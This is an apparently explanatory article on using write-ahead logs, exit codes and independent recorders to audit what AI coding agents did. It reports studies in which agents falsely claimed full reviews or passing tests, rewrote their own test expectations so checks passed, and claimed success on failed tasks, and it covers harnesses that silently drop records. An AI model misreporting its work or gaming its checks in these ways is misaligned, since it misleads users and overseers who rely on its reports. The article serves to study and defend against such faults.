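# Write-ahead logs and exit codes as independent records of what an AI agent did

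## What an agent run leaves behind

A write-ahead log is a file in which a program notes each change before making it, and an exit code is a small number a program returns when it ends. Both can serve as records of what an AI agent did, which is useful because the usual record, the agent's own description of its work, is often wrong. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a function that reads dates. The agent edits a file, runs the project's tests and reports that the function works and that all tests pass. The test program, however, ended with exit code 1, which commonly signals at least one failure. If the report and the exit code refer to the same test run, they conflict. Resolving such a conflict depends on who wrote each account and who could have altered it before it reached the developer.

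### The parts of a run

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the results of the last. The model itself only produces text. The program that runs the agent, called the harness, sends the model its instructions and the history so far, reads the reply, carries out any requested actions, such as opening a file or starting a program, and adds the results to the history. It usually saves a transcript too. Claude Code, a coding product from the AI developer Anthropic, is one such harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. That makes sense for measuring performance, but for questions of evidence the two have to be considered separately, because they write different things and can fail independently.

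A tool call is a request in the model's reply that names a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command to run or text to write to a file. *EPISTEME* (2026), a proposal for a more trustworthy design of coding agents, treats tool calls as the means by which an agent changes the world. An effect is a change outside the model, such as a written file, a sent email or a changed database row. Not every call has an effect. Listing a directory changes nothing, but running tests may fill a database if the tests write to one. An agent's statement about an effect is also distinct from the effect itself. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that reports in its last message that a flight is booked, where what counts is whether the database holds a reservation.

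A process is a program in execution, with its own memory and open files, which the operating system tracks from start to end. On Unix and its descendants, a parent process can start a child process and wait for it to finish. In the date-reading case, the sequence would be roughly this. The model emits a tool call containing the test command. The harness starts a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), and the shell starts the test program. The test program runs the tests, prints the results and ends with exit code 1. The operating system holds that code until the shell collects it. If the shell has nothing further to run, it ends with the same code, which the harness then receives. The harness sends the model a message containing the printed output, sometimes shortened, and perhaps the exit code. The model then writes its report. A mistake at any of these handovers could produce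 the false sentence about the tests.

### Four accounts and their writers

A run of this kind can leave four accounts behind.

| Account | Writer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Narration | The model | Everything the model writes about its work, from progress messages to the final report |
| Harness record | The harness | The saved transcript or trace: replies, tool calls, returned output |
| Effects log | Whichever component has the job | An entry before each action and another after it |
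| Exit status | The ended program supplies the number, the operating system delivers it | A small number (the exit code), or the signal that killed the process |

Narration is the account that people read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that developers who delegate a task tend to read a report afterward instead of following each action, and that agents that resume the work later rely on similar notes. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they annotated. In one case, the agent had run a real check before making its claim. It ran a linter, a program that inspects source code for errors and formatting faults, but kept only the "Checked" lines of the output. These showed that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, but not whether it had found any problems.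 The agent reported "All clean," and a later check found a formatting error.

An agent's narration can also mislead by omission, even when every statement in it is true. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes an agent working on pytest, a Python testing tool. To get a baseline, the agent issued a shell command to back up its modified files, revert two of them and run the tests. The shell reverted the files but stopped on an undefined variable before running any tests. The agent restored its patch from the backups, ran the baseline again and reported the eventual results without mentioning the failure or the recovery.

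The harness record includes that episode, because the harness saves each command with the error it returned. It is the fullest of the ordinary accounts, but it also contains the model's narration. If a transcript includes the sentence "all tests pass", that is good evidence that the model wrote the sentence but no evidence about the tests. The record may also be incomplete. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were lost for this reason or one other reason in 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs that used one vendor's model, although each of those records looked orderly and complete.

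An effects log is a write-ahead log of an agent's actions, with an intent entry before each action and an outcome entry after it. Unlike the other three, it has to be built specially. The harness can write it, as can a separate service through which the calls pass or, in a poor design, the agent itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes such a pattern, in which a worker durably records an intent and an identifier for the operation before committing anything to an outside system, so that a replacement can find the pending operation if the worker dies. "Intent" here means only the action about to happen. In *EPISTEME* it also involves classifying the action, since the model must declare what kind of action it is taking before the harness will run the command. The argument for this extra step is that a log records what happened but not why.

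When a program ends normally, it chooses its exit code, and the operating system delivers that code to the parent process. (If a signal kills the program, the system reports the signal instead.) The delivery is reliable, but the code is accurate only if the program chose it correctly. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on limiting and checking agent loops, reports an accidental example. Its experiment controlled several command-line agents from outside, and one of them lacked permission to write files. That agent could not do its work but still exited with a success code. In another probe, it created the requested file in its own scratch directory, outside the workspace, and reported "Created and verified." Exit codes alone would not have revealed the fault, but the experiment's completion check inspected the workspace itself, found it unchanged, and rejected the work four times.

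### What the two records were made for

Databases keep write-ahead logs to survive crashes. A database stores its tables in files on disk, and since rewriting those files for every transaction would be slow, it makes changes in memory first and copies them to disk later. A power failure in between would lose them. To prevent this, the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, states in *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* that the system may write a change to the data files only after it has flushed a log record describing the change to permanent storage. After a crash, the database reads the log and redoes any changes that had not reached the data files. The copy of the manual hosted by the Japanese project pgsql-jp explains that after a checkpoint, when the database writes all pending changes to disk, recovery no longer needs the earlier log segments and the system can recycle or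 remove them. Some installations archive the segments to keep a longer history. In *The Wonderful World of WAL*, the PostgreSQL developer Bruce Momjian lists the log's purposes as crash recovery, restoring a database to a chosen moment, and replication to other servers, but does not list audit. Crash recovery guards against a machine that stops, so it can rely on the database's own log, whereas an auditor may have to suspect the program that wrote the log.

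A shell has to know when a command has finished so that it can accept the next one, and the exit code also indicates whether the command worked. According to the *exit(2)* page of the 7th Edition UNIX Programmer's Manual, the call that ends a process closes its files, notifies the parent if the parent is waiting, and makes the low-order 8 bits of the status available to it. That allows 256 values, with 0 for success by convention. The system discards the status once the parent has collected it, and the status does not identify the command, the time, or the version of the files under test. Non-zero codes are also common, whether or not the agent succeeds. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that agents' test commands ended with a non-zero code 21.32% of the time on tasks that the agents failed to resolve and 19.75% of the time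 on tasks that they resolved, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer who finds a lone 1 somewhere in a run therefore learns little from it unless something other than the code itself links it to the particular test run that the agent's report describes.

### Independent of whom

A record is independent only of those who could not have written or changed it, so anyone who calls a log independent needs to name the party it is independent of. A log that the harness keeps is independent of the model's narration if the agent cannot reach the file with its own shell commands, but it is not independent of the harness. Such a log may well settle whether the model misdescribed its work. When the dispute is about whether the harness dropped or altered something, the log is only a record the harness made of its own actions, and Dai and colleagues call a record in that position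 hearsay, after the courtroom rule. They also found that readers lose track of the difference. Three AI models read the records of agent runs and marked which of their cited passages rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models claimed such support for 18 to 55 percentage points more of their citations than a mechanical check of authorship found.

A hash chain does not stop the program that writes a log from recording false entries. Dai and colleagues added one to the coding harness aider. Each entry carried a fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so any later edit would break the sequence. In 14 runs they made the harness omit the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it insert a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it protects integrity, meaning that entries have not changed since they were written, and these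 entries were already false when written. The team also audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own runtime.

The same rule applies to the exit code in the date-reading case. The operating system passed the number to a parent process and then discarded it, so the developer can only read a copy. The harness normally makes that copy, so the exit code in a transcript is part of the harness's record. It is evidence against the agent's report that the tests pass, but it cannot show that the harness recorded the run correctly. Checking that requires the exit code to reach an independent recorder, a process that writes a record of the run and that neither the agent nor its harness can alter or bypass.

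Dai and colleagues also tested this case by inserting code that changed a failing test's output into a passing one before the model or the transcript received it. Their own ledger, kept by a process outside the harness, recorded the test process's exit code. That exit code revealed the altered output in all 11 runs that had a failing result to rewrite, and it raised no alarm on 14 controls. A model that reports passing tests in this situation is repeating what the harness showed it, so a conflict between its report and the exit code does not by itself show that the model was dishonest.

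Even an exit code recorded by an outside process depends partly on the agent, which chooses the command and often writes the tests. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a run in which MiniMax-M2.5 was working on a regular expression for log files. When one of its own test cases disagreed with the expression, the agent decided that the test's expectation was wrong. It wrote a final set of tests with new expectations and reported "All tests pass," but the outside grader's test failed. An exit code of 0 from the agent's final test script would have been genuine, but it would have confirmed only that the expression met the expectations the agent had just rewritten.

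## How far agents' reports depart from what they did

Agents' reports on long runs leave things out, because a report that listed every action would be as long as the transcript. These omissions do harm when a reader assumes that there are no gaps because the report mentions none. Reports can also contain false statements, even when they are otherwise thorough. Several groups of researchers measured these faults in 2026, most of them by comparing what agents wrote with the transcripts of the same runs.

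### What a summary leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded while using agents in their own repositories. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report. They used a language model to split the reports into claims, then matched each claim to an action in the tool-call log, by file name or command where possible and otherwise with a model's help. In the 5,115 sessions that had both a usable report and a log, the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

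Much of that gap comes from the counting method. Each claim could match only one action, so a sentence such as "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as mentioning one edit and omitting eleven. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report contained four claims, so a report of that length on such a session could get credit for at most about 7% of the actions, however candid it was. The share of unmentioned actions was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's lines than in sessions where the developer kept them. The one-in-eleven figure measures how much reports compress, and it is not evidence of dishonesty.

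The compression still makes it hard to reconstruct a run from its report. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, its answers scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. They also found that the further a session had departed from the agent's original plan, the more the sequence of actions implied by the report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). This measure is coarse because each report contains about four claims, but it suggests that a developer who checks a report against the plan may find that the two agree even though the agent did something else.

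Some claims in the same sessions were false, and brevity does not explain them. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files for text but never run a test program. Another reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, although the log contained no push command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to estimate how common such claims are, and it rated 35.3% of the claims it checked as unsupported. In a hand check of 99 of its verdicts, the model had accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder accepted 36%, with agreement only slightly better than chance. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the 35.3%.

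### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Narrow claims are much easier to check against a record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents had opened the files they were supposed to review. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks of 100 to 519 files each, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Agents are prompted to write a short brief and describe how they scoped their review. In every task, the files fit into each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so lack of room does not explain why those models skipped files.

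A program searched the tool results in each transcript for lines that occur in only one file. The test was lenient, since one such line was enough to count a file as touched. If any file remained untouched, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classified the report as disclosing the gap, omitting it or falsely claiming a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of report misleading. They repeated the classification eight times, and the verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the incomplete runs.

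Twelve models made 1,140 runs. In 774 of these (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched, and in 622 of those 774 (80.4%), its report was misleading.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a full review | Silent about the gap | Admitted the gap | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 66.7% |
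| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |

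Each model made 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks and made 40.

The models differed in how their reports misled as well as how often. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, but all of them contained outright false claims, whereas Grok 4.6 mostly misled by omission. In the most extreme run that Smyth and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported having read all 240 in full. Omissions can be harder to spot. On a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file does not show its text to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. A compiler's exit code of 0 would have supported the claim without revealing that those modules were unread.

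Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 720 of 1,237 defects (58.2%), while agents that touched every file missed 342 of 1,055 (32.4%). The false claim did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, probably in part because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. Detection depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose lines had all appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the others. A false claim of full coverage adds to the damage because it removes the warning that would have led the user to look further.

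In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents, which do part of the work for the main agent. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But agents were no more likely to disclose the gaps that remained, and the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

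These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they tuned the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. Their measure also shows only whether text reached the model. Some agents read a faulty proof, restated the bad step in corrected form, and certified that they had checked the argument line by line. The transcript shows that these agents opened the file, but not whether they checked the proof.

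### Real edits reported as working fixes

Yang and colleagues looked at ordinary development work, where claims are more varied. Their sessions also came from SWE-chat, so their data are not independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's. They took one report from each of 435 randomly sampled sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). One author labeled the claims against the conversation and tool records that preceded the report, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something identifiable that went beyond them. The absence of a test alone was not enough. Of the 162 reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. Claims that the records could not settle did not count as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher.

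Yang and colleagues built a taxonomy from a different set of 339 claims, each of which a user had challenged and the agent had then corrected or admitted was wrong. This selection favors faults that users notice, so the proportions below may not hold for reports in general.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although some of the page's controls still lacked the requested dropdown |
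| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A count of 14 pending to-do items when the directory listing showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Silent audio blamed on a component that no test had isolated |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Production "deployed and healthy", based on a health result for an older version |

Some claims fall into more than one category. Overstated success is the most common, and it often accompanies real work. In one session, a user reported that a program was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program used them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged this, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded every piece of SQL (the language of database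 commands) it received, because each piece began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it reported, and a log of file changes would have confirmed that, but only a check of the database could have shown that the tables were still missing.

The agent in this case need not have intended to deceive, since it may have assumed that calling a table-creating routine creates tables. The larger studies do not need to assume intent either. Smyth and colleagues compare a statement with the tool results, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich state that their data do not show intent. One possible cause is training, which Smyth and colleagues suggest may reward work that looks finished without reliably distinguishing it from work that is finished. They did not test this.

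### Reports checked against the environment

All the rates so far compare the agent's narration with the harness record, so they cannot reveal errors in the record itself. In the runs where Dai and colleagues rewrote a failing test's output, a report of passing tests would have counted as faithful by any of these measures, and someone reading the transcript could easily have missed the change. The rates therefore measure how often two accounts of a run disagree, which may differ from how often agents make false statements.

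In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) checked agents' claims of success against an outside test. The 9,876 runs came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. At the end of each run, a program compares the state of the environment with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed this test. Advani searched the agents' closing messages for phrases that claim success or admit failure, and counted a failed run as a false success if the agent claimed success and admitted no failure. Human labels agreed with the phrase search in 91.5% of 200 runs checked by hand.

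The search found 616 false successes, or 35.6% of the failed runs and about 6% of all runs. As a share of failed runs, they ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning in the Qwen runs tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked, rather than checks on whether it had.

The type of task made an even larger difference. False successes made up between 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can independently check the state of the environment. Advani hypothesizes that an agent might be less likely to claim a repair when the customer can see that the device still does not work. The evidence for this is thin, because the 3% rests on 15 cases in a single domain whose tasks also differ in other ways.

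He found a higher rate in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for shopping, music and payments. An agent finishes a task there by writing a status of success or fail to a database, and separate tests check the state of the apps. Agents reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. This figure covers only two agent designs, because the other two always wrote success when they finished, so their status gave no information. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The agent chose the value of the status field, so the field is the agent's own account of its work, just as a written sentence would be, even though it looks more objective.

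### What a model judge can and cannot see

In Advani's tests, models that read an agent's transcript could not reliably tell whether the work had succeeded. He tried five judge models and five kinds of prompt, and scored each by the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine success. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The best score on tau2-bench was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve on it. The judges there tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success, whatever the outcome. On AppWorld, where they had to separate false successes from admitted failures using only the sequence of calls, the best score was 0.54.

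A simple statistical classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies did better, scoring about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its alarms were false, and its score fell to 0.69 or lower when he trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Because it had learned how false successes tend to read in one setting, it is useful for choosing which runs to inspect but does not verify whether they succeeded.

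Yang and colleagues obtained much better results with FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, a far newer model than any of Advani's judges. It splits a report into claims and compares each with the preceding records, guided by their taxonomy. On 2,356 claims, it found 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of those it flagged were unfaithful. Some of FaithDetector's errors came from requiring too much evidence. For example, one agent reported that installing packages had created a lock file, which lists the exact versions installed. The annotators accepted this as the command's normal effect, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

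FaithDetector had to match labels that annotators had derived from the same records, while Advani's judges had to predict the state of an environment. The difference in scores could come from the newer model, the claim-by-claim method, or the records containing what FaithDetector needed. A small experiment on agent loops, in which an agent repeatedly changes something and decides whether to keep the change, is relevant to the last possibility. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator outside the agent's reach calculated the number of sign-ups from features of the page, such as its size and the number of steps in the form.

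The experiment compared three ways to decide whether to keep each change, using the agent's own claim, a stronger model as judge, or the simulator. Each was tested in three runs of six cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. The judge could read the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up numbers. It was stricter than the agent, yet 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. It approved a new banner and a list of benefits on the grounds that they made the page easier to use, but sign-ups fell by 23. Sign-ups started at an average of 33.3 and ended at 76.7 under the agent's own verdict, 86.7 under the judge and 113.0 under the simulator.

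Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task in which success was visible in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. None of the changes the judge accepted on this task was unproductive. This supports their view that the judge had failed earlier for lack of information, but only weakly, because the experiment was a pilot with three runs per arrangement and used a formula to simulate the world. Park and Choi also widened their definition of an unproductive change after registering it. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and under it no arrangement would have shown the fault on the sign-up task. Even when success was visible, half of the changes accepted on the agent's own claim brought the page no closer to the requirements.

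## Stating a claim so that a record can settle it

One of the agents that Yang and colleagues studied ended a job with the report "Done." It had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch to the main repository. But the user wanted to update an existing pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), which drew on a contributor's own copy of the repository. A log of actions would confirm the push, and an exit code could confirm the tests, but neither would settle whether the job was done. To use such records, a reader first has to turn the report into statements that a record could support or contradict.

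### Splitting a report into claims

Yang and colleagues define a claim as a checkable statement within a report. "Done" contains at least three here: that the agent merged the changes, that the merged code passed its tests, and that the pull request now included the merge. Only the last was false. Separating it from the others credits the agent for the work it did and shows what remains to be done.

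They propose that a completion claim should name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. In another of their sessions, an agent started a rebuilt plugin in isolation, with a mock object in place of the real client program. Startup took 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung when the user tried it. They suggest reporting instead that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a mock client and that startup in the real application was still unchecked. They have not tested whether reports in this form change what readers decide.

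Splitting a report does not guarantee an answer. Yang and colleagues' taxonomy covers 339 of the 395 disputed claims they collected. They could not classify the other 56 because the records did not establish the state of the work.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the splitting. It uses several language models with separate roles to check a finished run. One model divides the run into claims before any check, so that the results cannot influence what the system checks. Another lists conditions that should together guarantee each claim. A critic model then looks for counterexamples. If every condition could hold while the claim is false, a condition is missing, and if the claim could be true while a condition fails, that condition is too strict. For "Done", the condition "a push succeeded" alone would fail the first test, since a push to the wrong repository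 satisfies it. The critic may overlook a counterexample, but a person can apply the same two tests by hand.

### Kinds of claim

The date-reading repair could give rise to claims of seven kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| An action occurred | "I ran the tests" | An entry for the test process, from a writer other than the model |
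| Actions occurred in a certain order | "I ran the tests after my last edit" | Entries for both actions, ordered by one recorder |
| An action happened exactly once | "I sent the release notice once" | One entry, and proof that the recorder captured every sending |
| Nothing else happened | "I changed only the date function" | A complete record of changes, or a comparison of before and after |
| The result holds | "The new function is in the file" | An inspection of the file |
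| The result is correct | "The function reads dates properly" | A standard of correctness and checks against it |
| The agent meant it | "I kept the old format on purpose" | None in a record of actions |

Claims about which actions an agent took, in what order and how many times, concern the history of the run, while claims about results concern the state it left behind. Sun and colleagues require each condition to specify whether the record of tool calls is enough to settle it or the system must examine the delivered state. A record of tool calls can neither satisfy nor refute a condition of the second kind. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes a case that supports this rule. An agent reported applying a commit (a saved set of changes) to a workspace exactly once, but the test environment had recorded no local application, and a file that the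 commit should have brought over was still missing. Even a "completed" entry in the log of effects would not have shown that the workspace had reached the intended state.

The order of events can matter even when the final state is right. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark in which the workspace changes while the agent is working, requires the agent to look at the workspace after the change and before its own next edit. The finished files don't record whether it did, so the evaluator reads the event history. Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that sequence numbers in such a history establish the order that the writer declared, but not that one event caused another or that nothing was happening in parallel.

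"Nothing else happened" is the hardest claim about actions to support. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on old desktop software, compares snapshots from before and after a run and rejects unexpected changes, but only in the files, database rows and application state that it monitors. It would miss a change anywhere else, or one that the agent made and reversed between the snapshots. Searching a log for a forbidden action can also miss one. The checking system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lets a model flag a tool call as absent, but uses the flag only to decide where to check.

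An agent's edit can be in place without having the intended effect. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. The new number was in the file, but the user interface still asked for 100 results with every search, so the default never applied. No record of the edit could have revealed this without a statement of what the user should see and a test of whether they saw it.

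A record of an agent's actions cannot establish what the agent meant. If the agent logs a reason, the entry shows only that the agent wrote it. Signing the entry does not help because, as Brömme notes, a signature ties a record to a key but does not establish the signer's intent or honesty.

### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim about an agent auditable when its author has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

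- the policy that the actions should meet, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

This definition adapts one from assurance work in accounting, where a practitioner asks before accepting an engagement whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Even without checking a log, a reviewer can tell that the claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test.

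Zhao and colleagues' main example is a firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without specifying a policy, a period, a record or who writes that record. They rewrite the claim to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorization server that other staff run. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents), and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. The relevant records are the agent's own log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email has to pass through.

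The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A firm could therefore support it without showing that a person approves every external email.

The same four elements suit a single coding run if the standard of success replaces the policy. The developer in the date-reading case might write that the project's full test command, run on the files as the agent's last edit left them, ended with exit code 0, according to a recorder outside the harness. Fixing this in advance prevents anyone from deciding later that an earlier run or a smaller set of tests was good enough. The developer doesn't claim that the function works, because an exit code alone cannot settle that.

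### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues define three verdicts for a claim that every action in scope meets a policy. The claim is contradicted when the required records establish that an authentic action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each of those actions conforms. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

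Other researchers use the same three-way division. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) classifies claims by whether an agent's observations show them to be true, show them to be false or leave them open. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework that Zhao and colleagues extend, applies the division to single actions. It proves that a policy is undecidable if it depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, however many events the log holds. For instance, a mail log that doesn't record recipients cannot settle a rule about recipients.

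An undecidable claim differs in kind from a contradicted one. For one of the emails in the example, the agent's log listed no grant, and the firm had lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No surviving record showed a grant, but a grant might have existed, so Zhao and colleagues hold that reporting a violation would be an error. The lost log is a separate fault in record-keeping.

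### Two emails without a grant

Zhao and colleagues constructed the records in this example for teaching, without running an agent. The cases show how the reasoning works but do not test how well auditors could apply it.

On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address (tx-23). Its log contained a confirmation under a user's account, made in the agent's chat window, but named no grant. The gateway logged the delivery with an attachment hash that matched the agent's entry. The server's log was complete for the period in which someone could have approved a grant, and it contained no grant covering the email. This email alone therefore contradicts the claim about March. The confirmation does not count as a grant, because P-7 requires one from the server and the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. The user may still have wanted the email sent. If the server's log had a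 gap during that period, the claim would be undecidable.

In the other case, the agent's log had a valid signature and hash chain. It listed three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent might have sent the fourth by a route that its log did not cover, the log might have dropped the entry, or a person might have used the same account. The server held no grant for this email either, yet Zhao and colleagues judge the case undecidable.

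The two verdicts differ because the records identify the agent as the sender in only one case. For tx-23, the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent the email. For the fourth email, the gateway recorded only a shared account, and if a person sent it, a claim about the agent doesn't cover it. The gateway could resolve this by also recording which program sent each message.

### When two histories leave the same records

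Zhao and colleagues justify these verdicts with a short proof within an explicit model. In the model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

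1. Suppose that in one history of March the agent sends two emails, each with a valid grant, and logs both.
2. In another history it sends the same two and a third without a grant, and leaves the third out of its log.
3. The agent's log is identical in the two histories, so a rule that reads only this log has to return the same verdict for both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
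5. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" in both.

The argument holds whoever or whatever applies the rule. A stronger judge model has the same log as a weaker one, so it cannot do better without risking error. Soundness is a strict demand, and an auditor might reasonably accept some risk, for example after finding that the agent's logs had matched the gateway's for a year. Zhao and colleagues leave aside sampling and tolerable error, although professional audits rely on both.

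The principle is older than AI agents. In runtime verification, the study of checking programs as they run, a monitor may output "true" only if the property holds in every execution consistent with what it has observed. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system in which an error is invisible and everything afterwards looks normal, so no monitor could detect it. In another example, the error is also invisible but always leads to a visible event, from which a monitor can infer the error. An action missing from an agent's log can be discovered in the same way if it has to leave a trace in some other record.

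**One exception is enough to contradict a universal claim.** Take the claim that a grant covered every action in scope. Suppose the records show an action in scope, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it. Under the model's assumptions, every history that fits those records includes the action but no covering grant, so the claim is false in all of them, even if many other records are missing. Some claims can be contradicted without a complete log. If the policy forbids emails to a certain address, an authentic record of the agent delivering one there is enough to show a violation.

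To support a claim, an auditor needs independent records in which any violation would have appeared. Suppose a violation could always occur without changing the independent records that the rule reads. Then, even if the claim is true, the records would be the same if a violation had occurred and the audited party had left it out of its own log. A sound rule therefore cannot return "supported". An email gateway provides the needed records only if no email can bypass it, which is a fact about the mail system that the gateway's own log cannot establish.

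**Approvals also need an independent record.** If the agent's log is the only record that a person approved an email, the log could be the same even if nobody did, because the model rules out invented actions but not invented approvals.

One authentic entry supports a claim that something happened at least once, such as "I ran the tests", but contradicting the claim requires a record that would have shown any test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no push command in the log of an agent that had reported a push. That absence was evidence against the report only to the extent that the log would have captured a push. Two authentic entries contradict a claim that something happened exactly once, but a single entry supports it only if the recorder could not have missed another.

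### Integrity and completeness

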